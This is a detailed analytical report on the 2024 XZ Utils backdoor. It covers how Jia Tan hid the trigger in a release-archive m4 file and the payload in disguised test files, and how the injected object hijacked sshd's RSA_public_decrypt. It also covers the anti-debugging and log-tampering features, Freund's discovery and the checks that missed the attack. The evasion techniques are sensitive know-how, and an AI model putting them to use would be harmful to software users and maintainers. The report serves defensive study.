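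Automake is the more relevant program because it includes aclocal. OmniOS's *aclocal*, the manual page for version 1.18.1, describes "--force" only as always updating the output file. Burton's (2026) summary of the version 1.19 release notes, in *automake*, mentions neither serial numbers nor this option. Debian accepted version 1.20 into its experimental branch on 10 November 2026. The hundred latest entries in GNU's change log for Automake include that version, and none is about serial numbers or "--force".

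### Why the attacker kept the trigger out of Git

Splitting the backdoor let Jia Tan put each half where people expected to find that type of file. Odd binary files are normal in a compression library's test directory, and extra m4 files are normal in a release archive. Cox notes that the compiled code would have looked suspicious in the repository under a name like "evil.o". The trigger was readable text, so Collin could have reviewed it if it had been committed.

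The split also kept the backdoor away from the people most likely to debug it. Any developer who built from the repository used the m4 files on their own machine and got a clean liblzma. A distribution's systems could show slow logins and memory errors that the project's own developers, running the same version from Git, could not reproduce. An automated test that built from the repository could not reproduce them either, whatever it was designed to find.

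The attacker could change the payload without writing a new trigger. Cox gives a single set of changes to build-to-host.m4 for both releases, and the same search and character swap worked on the revised test files in 5.6.1.

Jover was not sure that the split mattered much. He wrote that most of the backdoor was in Git anyway, and he saw little difference between smuggling something in through Git and through an archive. In his view, a maintainer whom everybody trusts can hide malicious changes in plain sight unless others pay extremely close attention.

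One of Jia Tan's other commits supports him. In February 2024, Jia Tan committed a new check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. A stray full stop made the check always fail, so builds made with CMake, an alternative to Autotools, left out the protection without any warning. No one pointed out the full stop until Freund's disclosure sent people back through the commits, by which time it had been in the public repository for at least four weeks.

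But a full stop is much easier to overlook than 19 lines of code that pass a file to a shell. The full stop may also have harmed nobody, since the person who reported it to the mailing list knew of no distribution that built XZ Utils with CMake. The commit shows that a small act of sabotage could go unnoticed in the repository. It is weaker evidence that the trigger could have gone unnoticed there, and the attacker evidently preferred not to try.

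### What a reader of the repository could see

Someone who read every commit up to version 5.6.1 could have seen the name build-to-host.m4 appear in m4/.gitignore, the new test files and their descriptions, and the later commit that replaced two of the files. They could also have worked out from the gettext call in configure.ac that a recent gettext would bring in build-to-host.m4, but each of these details had an ordinary explanation.

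A reader of the public repository could not have seen what was in Jia Tan's copy of build-to-host.m4. If they had been suspicious enough to decompress bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, they would have got an error partway through, which matched the accompanying description of the file's middle part as corrupt. The command that repaired the file was in the release archive. A determined analyst might have guessed that somebody had swapped a few characters, but would first have needed a reason to think that a file labelled as broken was hiding something.

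After the attack, Collin and others discussed rewriting the repository's history to remove the malicious files, which would have meant dropping eight commits. Collin, writing as Larhzu, said the main benefit would have been to stop antivirus programs from flagging the files. They left the history as it was. He considers the files harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the Git repository.

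## The payload in the public repository

On 23 February 2024, the day before releasing 5.6.0, Jia Tan committed two compressed test files to the public repository. The files, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma, contained the payload: two shell scripts and a compiled object file. Anyone could download them, but decompressing them normally did not produce readable scripts or a recognisable object file.

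### Test files without source code

XZ Utils had a directory of such files long before Jia Tan arrived. They test whether the decompressor accepts valid input and rejects damaged input. According to the directory's README, which Cox quotes in *The xz attack shell script*, many of the files were made by hand with a hex editor, a program for changing individual bytes, so there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". Cox accepts this as unavoidable for a library that reads file formats, since testing how a program handles a wrong byte requires a file that contains one. But anyone reviewing a new test file had little more than a description to check it against.

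Jia Tan's description of bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz was accurate but incomplete. The file had three streams, or self-contained blocks of compressed data. The first and third were valid and contained only the words "Hello" and "World" between hash signs. The middle stream had a correct header and footer, and the corrupt data between them was the first script.

The other file, good-large_compressed.lzma, decompressed without errors, as its name suggested it would. The security researcher Gynvael Coldwind, whose analysis appeared in reply to Freund's disclosure, found that the output began with the letter A repeated 1,024 times, followed by stretches of binary data alternating with more filler. A mixture of repetitive and random-looking data is reasonable test input for a decompressor, so even a reviewer who looked at the output might have accepted it as a test file.

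Freund noted that 5.6.0 did not use the two files for any tests. But according to Collin's review notes at Tukaani, the project's test script selects files by name pattern, so it automatically runs a decompression test on new files in the directory. In March, Jia Tan also added a test specifically for bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, which checked that the file's first stream would decompress on its own. Collin counts that test among the backdoor commits.

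The preparations had begun a month before the two files appeared. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) date the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024 and count eight malicious commits in a data set of 1,020. Collin describes the first preparatory commit as very similar to existing code for ARM64 processors. He has kept one harmless commit from that month in case somebody adds proper test files together with a program that generates them. With such a program, a reviewer could recreate a test file and compare it with the committed one, which nobody could do with Jia Tan's files.

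### The cover story for the March replacement

The Valgrind errors and some crashes in 5.6.0 came from a bug in the object file, whose code did not match the layout of the stack (the memory a program uses to track its function calls). To fix the bug, Jia Tan had to replace two binary test files, although they had been in the repository for only two weeks and there was no obvious reason to change them.

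On 8 March, Jia Tan committed a change to the ordinary source code that looked like a fix for the Valgrind errors. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls this an effective misdirection. The real fix came the next day, when Jia Tan replaced both test files and released 5.6.1. According to the commit message, the original files came from random data local to Jia Tan's machine, and the new ones used "a constant seed" so that people could reproduce them better in future. A random number generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed.

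This was a clever excuse because it presented replacing one unexplained file with another as a step towards reproducibility. But the message included neither the seed nor the program that had supposedly used it, and a reviewer could have tested the story by asking for both.

### From test file to object file

By the end of the configure run, the trigger in build-to-host.m4 had repaired bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and started the first script. The script located the source directory and decompressed good-large_compressed.lzma. To remove the filler, it discarded 1,024 bytes and kept the next 2,048, sixteen times, then kept a shorter final range. In 5.6.1 that range was 939 bytes, so the script kept 16 × 2,048 + 939 = 33,707 bytes.

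The first 31,232 of these bytes held the object file, compressed and encrypted, and the remaining 2,475 held the second script. The first script skipped past the object file, replaced every byte value in the rest with another according to a fixed table, decompressed the result and ran it. Cox suspects that the table was there so that anyone who extracted exactly these bytes would still not recognise them as compressed data.

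To extract the object file, the second script later selected the same 33,707 bytes, decrypted them with a variant of the RC4 cipher, and decompressed the part that contained the file. The attacker implemented the cipher in awk, a text-processing language available on practically every build machine.

| | 5.6.0 | 5.6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last range kept | 724 bytes | 939 bytes |
| Total kept after removing the filler | 33,492 bytes | 33,707 bytes |
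| Part holding the object file, compressed and encrypted | 31,264 bytes | 31,232 bytes |
| Part holding the second script, compressed | 2,228 bytes | 2,475 bytes |
| Object file after unpacking | 88,792 bytes | 88,664 bytes |

Published accounts differ on some of these numbers. Cox's walkthrough of 5.6.1 gives the size of the object as 88,664 bytes in the script and 88,792 in the commentary. Coldwind compared the two versions and found that the larger figure is the size in 5.6.0. Cox also says the first script kept the last 31,233 bytes of its selection, and Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* similarly gives 31,265 for 5.6.0. Coldwind explains that those numbers are the positions at which the script started reading, so it kept far fewer bytes.

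A determined analyst could get through all of these layers, since the scripts contained everything needed to undo the encryption. Coldwind published a full account of the stages the day after Freund's disclosure. The layers hid the payload from people who glanced at the files and from any automatic scanner that looked for scripts or compiled code in the repository.

### What the scripts did to the build

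The second script ran twice. The first time, at the end of configure, it edited the Makefile for liblzma. It scattered several new lines through the file, with names beginning with "am__" like those Automake generates. One name suggested a test directory, but its value was a single file. Another added line made the build run the hidden scripts again just before linking the library. The command that read the test file included the word "rpath", a common linker option, which had no real function there.

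By the script's second run, the compiler had produced object code for liblzma's CRC functions, which calculate checksums to detect damaged data. The script now unpacked the hidden object as liblzma_la-crc64-fast.o. The genuine file's name had an underscore in place of the last hyphen.

The script then passed an edited copy of the source file crc64_fast.c to the compiler without saving it to disk. The genuine code calls \_\_get_cpuid, with two underscores at the start, to find out which instructions the processor supports. The edited copy instead called \_get_cpuid, with one underscore, a function in the hidden object. The compiler merged the edited code and the hidden object into one file, which replaced the genuine object file. The script made a similar edit to the CRC32 code but did not add the hidden object again.

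The attacker took care to leave few traces. The compiler recorded the genuine source file's name in the debugging information, and the script deleted its temporary files. If a step failed, the script restored the genuine object files. The ordinary link step then built liblzma from whichever object files were in place. Someone who inspected the C source files on the build machine afterwards would have seen no change.

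The attack depended on configure and the compile step reading test files, which neither normally needs to do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running each phase of a build in a sandbox that exposes only the files it should use. For XZ Utils, separate rules would have stopped configure and the compile step from reading the two test files, which would have blocked the attack as it was carried out. An attacker who expected such a sandbox could have looked for another hiding place, for example among the files that configure is allowed to read, but binary data would have been harder to explain there.

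### The conditions under which the script acted

The second script checked the build environment before it changed anything. If a check failed, the script stopped without an error message and the build produced a library that did not contain the backdoor.

| Condition | What it achieved |
|---|---|
| A Linux system with an x86-64 processor | The object contained machine code for this type of system, so the script left other builds alone |
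| The GCC compiler and the GNU linker | The script relied on these tools to merge the object, so the check presumably prevented failed builds |
| A Debian or RPM package build | The backdoor went into packages that distributions built, and people who compiled the archive by hand usually got a clean library |
| Support for indirect functions and a shared library | The object had a way to run when a program loaded liblzma |
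| The expected source code, test files and Makefile lines | The script did not attempt edits that would not fit |

The package-build condition did the most to hide the backdoor. The script checked for the file debian/rules, which holds Debian's build instructions, or for a setting present during the build of an RPM package, the format that Fedora and Red Hat use. Freund thought this was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A developer who compiled the malicious archive in the usual way to check a reported fault would have found nothing wrong. The condition also confined the backdoor to the two families of distributions whose login servers the attacker could hope to reach.

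The attacker made mistakes in these checks. Version 5.6.1 added a test for Linux to the first script and repeated it five times. It also added a similar test to the second script, but without the necessary spaces around an equals sign, so that test had no effect. Cox credits Jakub Wilk with noticing this.

One check in the scripts looked for a source file called crc_x86_clmul.h, a name introduced on 11 January 2024, when Collin reorganised the code. Cox assumes that the attacker had developed the scripts well before then and had to adapt them to the new name. That is likely, because the code is complex and the release came six weeks after the change, but no earlier version of the scripts is known.

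### The extension mechanism in 5.6.1

The attacker had needed an excuse for the March replacement and would have needed another for any further fix. In 5.6.1 the attacker added a way to avoid this. Each time the second script ran, it searched the test directory for a file containing a particular pair of short marker strings. If it had found one, it would have taken the bytes between the markers, undone a simple byte replacement, decompressed the result and run it as a script. The configure and compile stages each had their own pair of markers.

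No file in either malicious archive contained the markers, so the mechanism was there for later use. Jia Tan could have changed the backdoor's behaviour without editing the existing test files, by committing one more to a directory where new files were routine.

The scripts also contained several commands that ran the contents of variables nobody had set. Cox suggests these were either leftovers from debugging or further places to add code. In any of these cases, a reader of the repository would have seen each later version of the backdoor as a small binary file with a plausible description.

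### From liblzma into the login server

The finished library reached OpenSSH's server, sshd, through the systemd patch that Debian and several other distributions apply. Przymus and Durieux explain that the patch calls sd_notify, a function in libsystemd, which depended on liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not apply the patch, so this route did not exist there.

When sshd starts, the dynamic linker loads its libraries and fills in tables with the addresses of their functions. The program uses these tables to call library functions, so anyone who can change an address in them can make sshd run a different function from the one its developers intended.

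The attacker got this opportunity from indirect functions, or ifuncs, the feature that Hans Jansen had contributed for choosing the fastest version of a function. The dynamic linker calls a small resolver function, which picks a version and returns its address. In liblzma, the resolvers checked whether the processor supported certain instructions, then chose either the fast or the generic version of the CRC code. After the attacker's edits, they called code in the hidden object to make this check.

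The backdoor depended on the timing of this call. A resolver can run at any point before the program first needs the function. For security, however, many distributions have the linker find all function addresses at startup and then make the address tables read-only, so that an attacker who exploits a memory error cannot redirect function calls. Resolvers have to run before the tables become read-only, so the hidden object could still change them in a program that had this protection switched on. The second script added the setting that makes the linker find addresses at startup to liblzma's link options if it was missing.

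Freund found that two of liblzma's resolvers, one for CRC32 and one for CRC64, called the object's function. On the first call, the function only increased a counter and returned the normal information about the processor. On the second, it examined the running program and, if the conditions were right, began replacing RSA_public_decrypt, a function that sshd uses from the cryptographic library libcrypto.

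The object could not replace RSA_public_decrypt immediately, because the linker had not yet found the function's address. It therefore attached itself to the linker's auditing feature, which can notify other code each time the linker resolves a function. When the linker resolved RSA_public_decrypt, the object entered the address of its own replacement in the table of function addresses and then detached itself. According to Securelist, the object found the parts of the linker it needed with a small built-in disassembler, a tool that interprets machine code.

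The object had its own conditions for acting, separate from those of the build scripts. Freund found that it acted only if the program had been started as /usr/sbin/sshd. Securelist and Lins et al. give the path as /usr/bin/sshd, but Freund's is more reliable, since he started the server under that path and observed the effect. He also found that the backdoor stayed inactive if the environment variable TERM was set, as it normally is when someone starts a program from a terminal, so an investigator who launched sshd by hand would have seen normal behaviour. The backdoor also detected some debugging tools, and Securelist found an environment variable that switched it off completely.

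### What the private key allowed

Despite its name, RSA_public_decrypt checks signatures. OpenSSH calls it when a client tries to log in with a certificate, which is a public key signed with another key. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explained how the attacker used this in a preliminary analysis, which a reader copied into the discussion of Freund's post. A certificate includes the signer's public key, and OpenSSH checks the signature as soon as it reads the certificate. A stranger can therefore pass this function a key of their choice before logging in.

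The attacker sent commands inside that RSA public key, in a very large number called the modulus. The replacement function first combined three values at the start of the modulus to obtain a command number, which had to be between 0 and 3. It then decrypted the rest of the modulus and checked an Ed448 digital signature.

Only someone with the attacker's private key could produce a valid signature. The object contained only the matching public key, so people who discovered the backdoor could study all of it but could not use it on anyone else's server. Securelist's *Hook analysis* reports that the attacker had hidden even the public key, and that the object reassembled the key's 456 bits from 456 of its own machine instructions.

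The signature also covered a hash of the key that identifies the server. If someone recorded a command sent to one server and replayed it to another, the backdoor would ignore it because the second server's key would not match.

The *Hook analysis* found that the backdoor let the attacker both run commands and bypass the login. Valsorda had earlier stressed that it ran commands and did not bypass the login. Two of its four commands made sshd allow logins as root, the administrator account with full control of the machine, and interfered with its password or key checks. One of them let the attacker log in with any username and password. A third command ran any instruction on the server under whichever user account the attacker chose, and the last closed the session.

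The backdoor could also alter the server's logs. Depending on the options the attacker sent, it suppressed most messages and replaced reports of successful logins with reports of failed ones, which are common on any server connected to the internet. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor against a real target, but because of this log tampering, a lack of log entries is weak evidence that no one did.

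If the signature was invalid or the data malformed, the replacement function passed the key to the original function, and the login proceeded or failed as usual. Valsorda pointed out that, as a result, nobody without the private key could write a reliable scanner to find infected servers over the network.

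## The checks the release passed, and how the backdoor was found

Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 went through the usual checks, almost all of which worked as intended. Some examined the repository, which lacked the trigger. Others examined the release archive, but only to check who had signed it or whether it built and ran. Nine days after the first release, a memory checker reported errors caused by the backdoor, but the people who saw them took them for an ordinary bug.

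| Check | Object examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading commits | The repository's history | The trigger was absent, and the payload looked like test data |
| Tests of compression | Builds from the repository and from the archive | Compression worked in both |
| Memory checks with Valgrind | The library in distributions' packages | Errors in 5.6.0 that looked like an ordinary bug, and none in 5.6.1 |
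| Google's OSS-Fuzz | A build from the repository | The library was clean |
| Signature | The archive | Valid, because Jia Tan had signed it |
| Packaging review | The archive's files and the resulting package | Nothing looked out of place |
| Reproducible builds | The archive and the package built from it | The two correspond, backdoor included |

### Commits and automated tests

On the day of the disclosure, Jones (2024) told other Fedora developers to forget about reviewing Git commits, because the first step of the injection was not in Git. Reviewers could still have questioned the commit that added the payload. The Debian developer Kekalainen (2025) points out in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* that the commit message had no explanatory text, that the commit added test data without test code, and that Jia Tan pushed it directly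 to the main branch without a pull request. But many legitimate commits are just as careless. Kekalainen thinks only another XZ developer could have seen that this one fell short of the project's usual practice.

In practice that meant Collin, who did read Jia Tan's work closely. His attention once helped the attacker. According to his review notes at Tukaani, his remark in January 2024 about the dictionary size, a compression setting, gave Jia Tan a good excuse to update part of the backdoor code.

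Automated tests had a better chance of catching the backdoor, because distributions ran some of them on the packaged library, which contained it. Most of these tests check whether a program works, and liblzma still compressed and decompressed data correctly. A test that logged in through sshd would probably have passed too, since logins without the attacker's key succeeded or failed as usual, only more slowly.

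Red Hat Bugzilla's *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024) reports that Valgrind, the memory checker, detected liblzma 5.6.0 writing to memory it should not touch. The errors appeared in the tests of PCP, a performance-monitoring toolkit, which run programs under Valgrind. On the morning of 4 March, Jones ran Valgrind on some of XZ Utils' own tests and found no errors. That afternoon he reproduced the fault in another project and posted a trace of the function calls that led to it.

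The trace included `_get_cpuid`, the entry point of the backdoor, so the name was in a bug report for more than three weeks before the disclosure. The genuine function of almost the same name would not usually appear in a trace, because the compiler normally merges it into the code that calls it. To see that anything was wrong, a developer would have had to compare the name with the source code and notice one missing underscore.

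Jones (2024) told Fedora's developers that the update was supposed to be a safe change, that he was still not sure what was going on, and that he had found a temporary workaround. The workaround was to build the package with ifunc support switched off. The hidden script skipped the injection if ifuncs were disabled, so Fedora had unknowingly removed the backdoor from its newest build, as Jones realised on 29 March.

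The developers had good reason to suspect an ordinary bug. The new ifunc code did contain one. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* gives it as the likely cause of crashes on Gentoo from 24 February, and Jia Tan fixed it on 5 March. Faults in the same part of the library, with a helpful maintainer working on them, suggested that the new code still had problems. After the disclosure, Mark W. (2024) urged readers of the Valgrind mailing list always to take the tool's memory errors seriously and investigate them, which Jones had done, though he was looking for a programming mistake.

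OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, had much less chance of finding anything. It compiled liblzma from the repository, so it fed malformed input to a clean library. The backdoor would have been missing from those builds even if Jia Tan had not asked for ifuncs to be switched off in them. OSS-Fuzz did not build a Debian or RPM package, and it used the Clang compiler, while the hidden script required GCC. Cox calls the request possible groundwork for the attack, but at most it may have kept Google's tests away from genuine bugs in the ifunc code.

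### The signature and the packaging review

Packagers who checked the signatures on 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 correctly found them valid, since Jia Tan had made both archives. Kekalainen demonstrates the check on a later version, 5.8.1, which Collin signed in April 2025. GnuPG, which Debian's tools use for this check, reports a good signature and then warns that nothing shows whether the key belongs to the person it names. Following up that warning would not have helped with Jia Tan's key, as James said of the key's chain of trust.

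Collin, writing as Larhzu, stated that he and Jia Tan had each signed only their own archives. After the disclosure, anyone with both public keys could therefore use the signatures to work out which older archives needed a closer look.

Packagers also examine what they import. Kekalainen audited Debian's XZ package to find out whether a diligent packager could have spotted the trigger, and he concluded that one could not, even when following good practice with git-buildpackage. This tool imports each new release into Debian's own Git repository and shows what the archive adds to the project's tagged files. For version 5.8.1, the additions include a configure script of 26,434 lines and a Libtool macro file of 8,488 lines, while build-to-host.m4 has 274. Code that runs text as commands is also so common in Autotools files that it isn't the warning sign it would normally be.

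The only clue Kekalainen could find was the macro file's serial number, 30, since copies in other Debian packages were numbered 3, 5a or 5b. He thought checking every macro file for such differences would take an insane amount of work. He already knew what the file did, so he probably did not underestimate how suspicious it looked. But he was considering what one volunteer could do with reasonable effort, and a specialist with a week to spend on the archive might have done better.

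Debian's procedures did not provide for a second reader either. Kekalainen describes Debian packaging as mostly solo work. Debian's policy does not require packagers to use Git, although about 93% of its source packages are on its Git server. Even for those, a developer can upload a new version without recording it there. Debian also had no system for checking that its source archives came from upstream, but the XZ archives would have passed such a check because they did come from upstream.

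### Why rebuilding reproduced the backdoor

Reproducible builds address the risk that someone tampers with a program while compiling it. Suppose two people build Debian's package from the 5.6.1 archive, each on their own machine, with the same compiler, build instructions and tool versions. If their packages are identical to the one Debian distributes, Debian's build machine probably added nothing of its own.

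XZ Utils suits this method well. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) rebuilt it from 17 snapshots of the NixOS distribution's package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023, and got bit-for-bit identical results every time. The backdoor would not have changed this, because its scripts unpacked the same object file on every machine. Rebuilders would therefore have produced the same binaries as one another and as Debian, all containing the backdoor.

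Careful rebuilders were more likely than careless ones to reproduce the backdoor, because the script acted only during a Debian or RPM package build. Verifying a distribution's package means recreating the original build conditions as exactly as possible, including those that activated the script. The results would have differed only if one of the rebuilders had started from the public repository instead of the release archive, a comparison that Malka proposes.

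The method was still useful in the cleanup. Debian's build machines had been running the backdoored library, so people worried that it might have interfered with other packages. Cascadian (2024), in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, rebuilt eleven security updates for Debian's stable version, along with the reverted XZ package, and found every one identical to Debian's copy. Cascadian cautioned that the machine used for the rebuilds might itself have run the backdoored library at some point, and that building the XZ package had pulled in an older copy of XZ Utils that may have been vulnerable. Cascadian also had not tried large programs such as Firefox and Chromium. The project's monthly report, Reproducible Builds (2024), concluded that Debian could say "with some confidence" that nothing had interfered with the builds.

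Patrakov (2024) made a similar comparison of two Arch Linux packages of 5.6.1, one supposedly vulnerable and one supposedly fixed, by translating the machine code of both libraries into readable instructions. The instructions were identical, so either both libraries had the backdoor or neither did. Patrakov concluded that neither did, because Arch builds neither Debian nor RPM packages. Arch had also switched to building from Git the day before the disclosure, which supports this conclusion.

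### How Freund found it

Freund was measuring the effect of small changes to the database PostgreSQL on a machine running Debian's development branch. Such measurements need a machine that is doing little else, so he looked for other programs using the processor. He saw sshd processes using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the logins they were handling failed immediately because of wrong usernames. Writing as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on the news site LWN, he explained that he had not noticed his own logins getting slower, although people often say he did. A reader there guessed that the failed logins came from automated password-guessing, which is routine on machines connected to the internet.

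He then used a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. It showed that sshd spent much of its time in liblzma, in code the profiler could not match to any function name. This made him suspicious. He also remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after he had updated some packages.

Freund reported in his 29 March disclosure that a login attempt under a nonexistent username took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards. The SSH client used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half second came from the server. The backdoor was searching for the functions it needed in the symbol tables, which list functions' names and addresses. OpenSSH starts a new server process for each connection, so the backdoor repeated this search at every login attempt.

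When Freund first started sshd by hand, the slowdown disappeared, because the backdoor checked its environment before acting. Besides the TERM variable, it looked for settings that make the dynamic linker print debugging or profiling information, and it required the language setting to be present. It also appeared to detect two debugging tools: rr, which records a program for later replay, and, in some situations, gdb.

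But once he had worked out the conditions, Freund could switch the backdoor on and off. On an older machine, even asking sshd for its help text took about half a second with the backdoor active and about a hundredth of a second without it. He used a feature of Intel processors to record which instructions ran in each case, and looked for the point where the recordings diverged. He had gdb stop the program just before that point, which led him to the altered functions in liblzma and to the replacement for RSA_public_decrypt.

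Freund at first thought that somebody had compromised Debian's package, and he sent Debian's security team a preliminary report. He then found that the code came from upstream. Because the project itself seemed to be involved, he informed a private mailing list for distributions instead of filing a bug report with the project. Others helped with the analysis, including Florian Weimer, who first isolated the hidden object file. In a follow-up message, Freund (2024) thanked those who had helped and apologised for publishing just before a holiday weekend.

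### How far the releases had spread

By then, 5.6.0 had been public for almost five weeks. Debian's unstable branch had contained it since 26 February and its testing branch since 5 March. *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, lists openSUSE's Tumbleweed and MicroOS as affected from 7 to 28 March and Kali Linux from 26 to 29 March. Its range of affected Debian versions begins with 5.5.1alpha, an earlier test version. That seems to be a precaution, since Collin names only 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 as backdoored.

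Fedora included the malicious releases in Rawhide, its development branch, and in the Fedora 40 beta. Red Hat (2024), in *urgent security alert fedora 41 and rawhide users*, identified two affected builds in the beta but said Fedora 40 did not appear to be affected by the actual exploit. Jones, however, examined Fedora's finished packages and found the payload in them, which is hard to reconcile with Red Hat's statement. People who had installed only the build with Jones's workaround were safe. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's commercial product, never included either malicious release.

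NixOS had also distributed the malicious release, but the backdoor was inactive there. Malka explains that NixOS normally prefers the archives GitHub generates from a repository. For XZ Utils, it instead used the archive with the ready-made configure script, because it needs the program before it has built Autoconf.

Most servers run stable versions, which had not yet adopted the new release, so nearly all the affected systems were running development or test versions. These systems still mattered because they are used by developers, who hold passwords and signing keys for other software.

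### The response, and the copies that remained

Debian responded on 28 March, the day of Freund's private report, with a package versioned 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1. That version number let ordinary updates replace 5.6.1 with the older code. Jia Tan had also made the 5.4.5 archive, so the first emergency fix relied on another release by the same person, when nobody could be sure it was clean.

Freund disclosed the backdoor publicly on 29 March. Red Hat had by then assigned it the identifier CVE-2024-3094, and it published a warning for Fedora users. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* notes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an alert the same day. Freund's post included a script by Vegard Nossum for checking whether a system was likely to be vulnerable, and the security company Binarly released a free scanner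 within 24 hours.

The next day, Debian stopped building packages so that it could reinstall its build machines from the stable version. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and blocked access to the project's repository. This made the public record of the attack harder to reach when many people wanted to study it. Collin still had a copy of the repository on his own server. GitHub restored his account on 2 April, and the repositories were available there again a week later. On 29 May he published clean releases, in which he had also removed the ifunc code.

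Updates do not reach container images, which package a program with the system files it needs and do not change after they are built. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) identified twelve Debian images on Docker Hub, a public collection of such images, that still contained the backdoor. Most are tagged 11 March 2024. Other people had built images on top of these, bringing the total to more than 35. Four of the images built on top were still the newest version their publishers offered.

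The true number is probably higher, because Binarly searched a list compiled by hand rather than all of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. It looked only at Debian-based images because Debian keeps its old ones online, so the figures leave out images based on Fedora or openSUSE.

Binarly asked Debian to remove the twelve images, but Debian left them in place. Its reason, according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*, was that the images were outdated anyway. The danger is small, as Binarly concedes. An attacker would need the private key and a network connection to a container running an SSH server, and most containers do not run one. But the people who built on these images evidently did not know they contained the backdoor, and would not have learned of it from an update.

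### Luck or a working defence

In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) wrote that the world had been "really, really lucky" and that, because detection had depended so much on luck, similar operations had probably succeeded before. Freund himself wrote on LWN that the discovery had required a lot of coincidences, and on Mastodon (as AndresFreundTec) that he had found the problem accidentally. He happened to need a quiet machine while strangers were trying to log in to it, and to remember an old Valgrind error. Kekalainen believes that without the half-second delay the backdoor would most likely have stayed hidden for months or years.

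Schneier's second claim is plausible, but the XZ case is weak evidence for it. One chance discovery shows that an attack can get past every planned check, but not how many other attackers have tried.

Others give more credit to the way open-source software works. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who uses a single name, told The Intercept that Freund could make the discovery only because the project was open. He could follow the delay from sshd into liblzma, and from there to the archive and the commits, without asking anyone's permission. The hosts of the podcast Oxide and Friends, who interviewed Freund, attribute the discovery to his habit of digging into details. On this view, the backdoor's discovery depended less on chance, even if it was chance that Freund was the one who found it.

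The Valgrind errors are the best evidence for this more hopeful reading. Red Hat's developers and Freund found them separately within weeks of the first release, on systems that people use partly to find faults before a stable version comes out. After Jia Tan removed the errors, Freund found a second symptom. With more users, more people would have noticed one of these symptoms, and someone might have investigated it as thoroughly as Freund did.

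But both symptoms came from flaws in the attacker's work. The Valgrind errors came from a bug that Jia Tan fixed within two weeks of the first release. The delay came from a slow search for functions, and a better programmer could presumably have made it too short to notice. Users who watch how their systems behave can catch a backdoor that disturbs something, but if this one had run faster, a login server waiting for the attacker's key would have behaved much like any other.

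## Comparing a release archive with its repository

Freund found the backdoor because it slowed down logins. Comparing the 5.6.1 archive with the repository could have revealed the altered build-to-host.m4 without that symptom, because the file was in the archive from the day of its release. But most ways of making that comparison would have listed the file among dozens of harmless ones.

### A worked comparison on XZ 5.6.1

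If a packager used diff, a standard tool that reports how files and directories differ, to compare the unpacked release archive with the repository tag v5.6.1, the output would be long. Kekalainen published the equivalent list for version 5.8.1 in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*. That archive omits 13 of the repository's files, such as the settings for automated tests, and adds more than 50 files with over 80,000 lines of text. The added files include a generated change log of 17,392 lines and 16 m4 files totaling 12,692 lines. One of the m4 files is build-to-host.m4, which is genuine in that version.

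The list for 5.6.1 would probably have been longer, because the project then also shipped generated web pages about the library. Collin has since dropped those pages. The altered file would have been one entry in that list, and a packager who looked up its name would have found the name legitimate.

The packager can remove most of this noise by running autogen.sh and "make mydist" on the tagged source and comparing the result with the official archive. Both archives then contain files such as the configure script and the change log. If the packager has gettext 0.22.4, the version Jia Tan used, both also contain a build-to-host.m4, so comparing file names reveals nothing odd. With Debian's gettext 0.21, only the official archive would contain that file, but the packager would soon find the innocent explanation that newer versions of gettext add it.

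Comparing the contents of the files works much better. If the tool versions match, the two copies of build-to-host.m4 differ by 27 added lines and a changed serial number. Malka prints this difference, which is much easier to read than the whole file. The configure script would also differ, because Autoconf expanded the altered macro into it. The other differences would be trivial, such as creation dates in the translation files.

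This comparison also requires less expertise than a code review. If a packager sees that a file supposedly copied from gettext differs from gettext's own copy, they have a reason to investigate, even if they don't understand m4.

The difficulty is matching the tool versions. A different version of Autoconf or Libtool can change large parts of the generated scripts, which would hide the attacker's lines among many harmless changes. A packager could avoid most of this problem by checking only the m4 files, comparing each with the genuine copies from different versions. James was building a tool for this in April 2024.

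### How often packages differ from their repositories

Such differences are common well beyond Autotools. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates from the tag. For 9, they could not identify where the code came from. The rest used archives that the developers uploaded or distributed separately.

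Researchers who study other package collections use "phantom file" to mean a file that is in the published package but not in its repository. *PyRadar* (2024) describes how to find such files in PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. The method hashes every file in the package and looks for the same hash among the repository's files. The search has to include submodules, which are other repositories embedded in the project's own, because leaving them out produces many false results.

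*Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) counted 123,000 phantom files in updates to packages on npm, the main collection for JavaScript. About 89% were JavaScript files, many of them probably generated by tools that translate one form of JavaScript into another. The count for PyPI was 146,564, but 84% came from one package that included the source of its project's website, leaving about 23,000 from other packages. Some phantom files probably got into packages by mistake, and the study recommends that maintainers publish a clean release when that happens.

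Java packages have the same problem. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) examined source files distributed with rebuilt packages and found that 23 of 28 packages had at least one file missing from the repository. In ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, one of the files that varied between builds has placeholders in the repository for the version number and build time.

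These counts give an idea of how many innocent differences a checker would have to explain, though they don't measure how many differences are malicious. A check that flagged every package that differed from its repository would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

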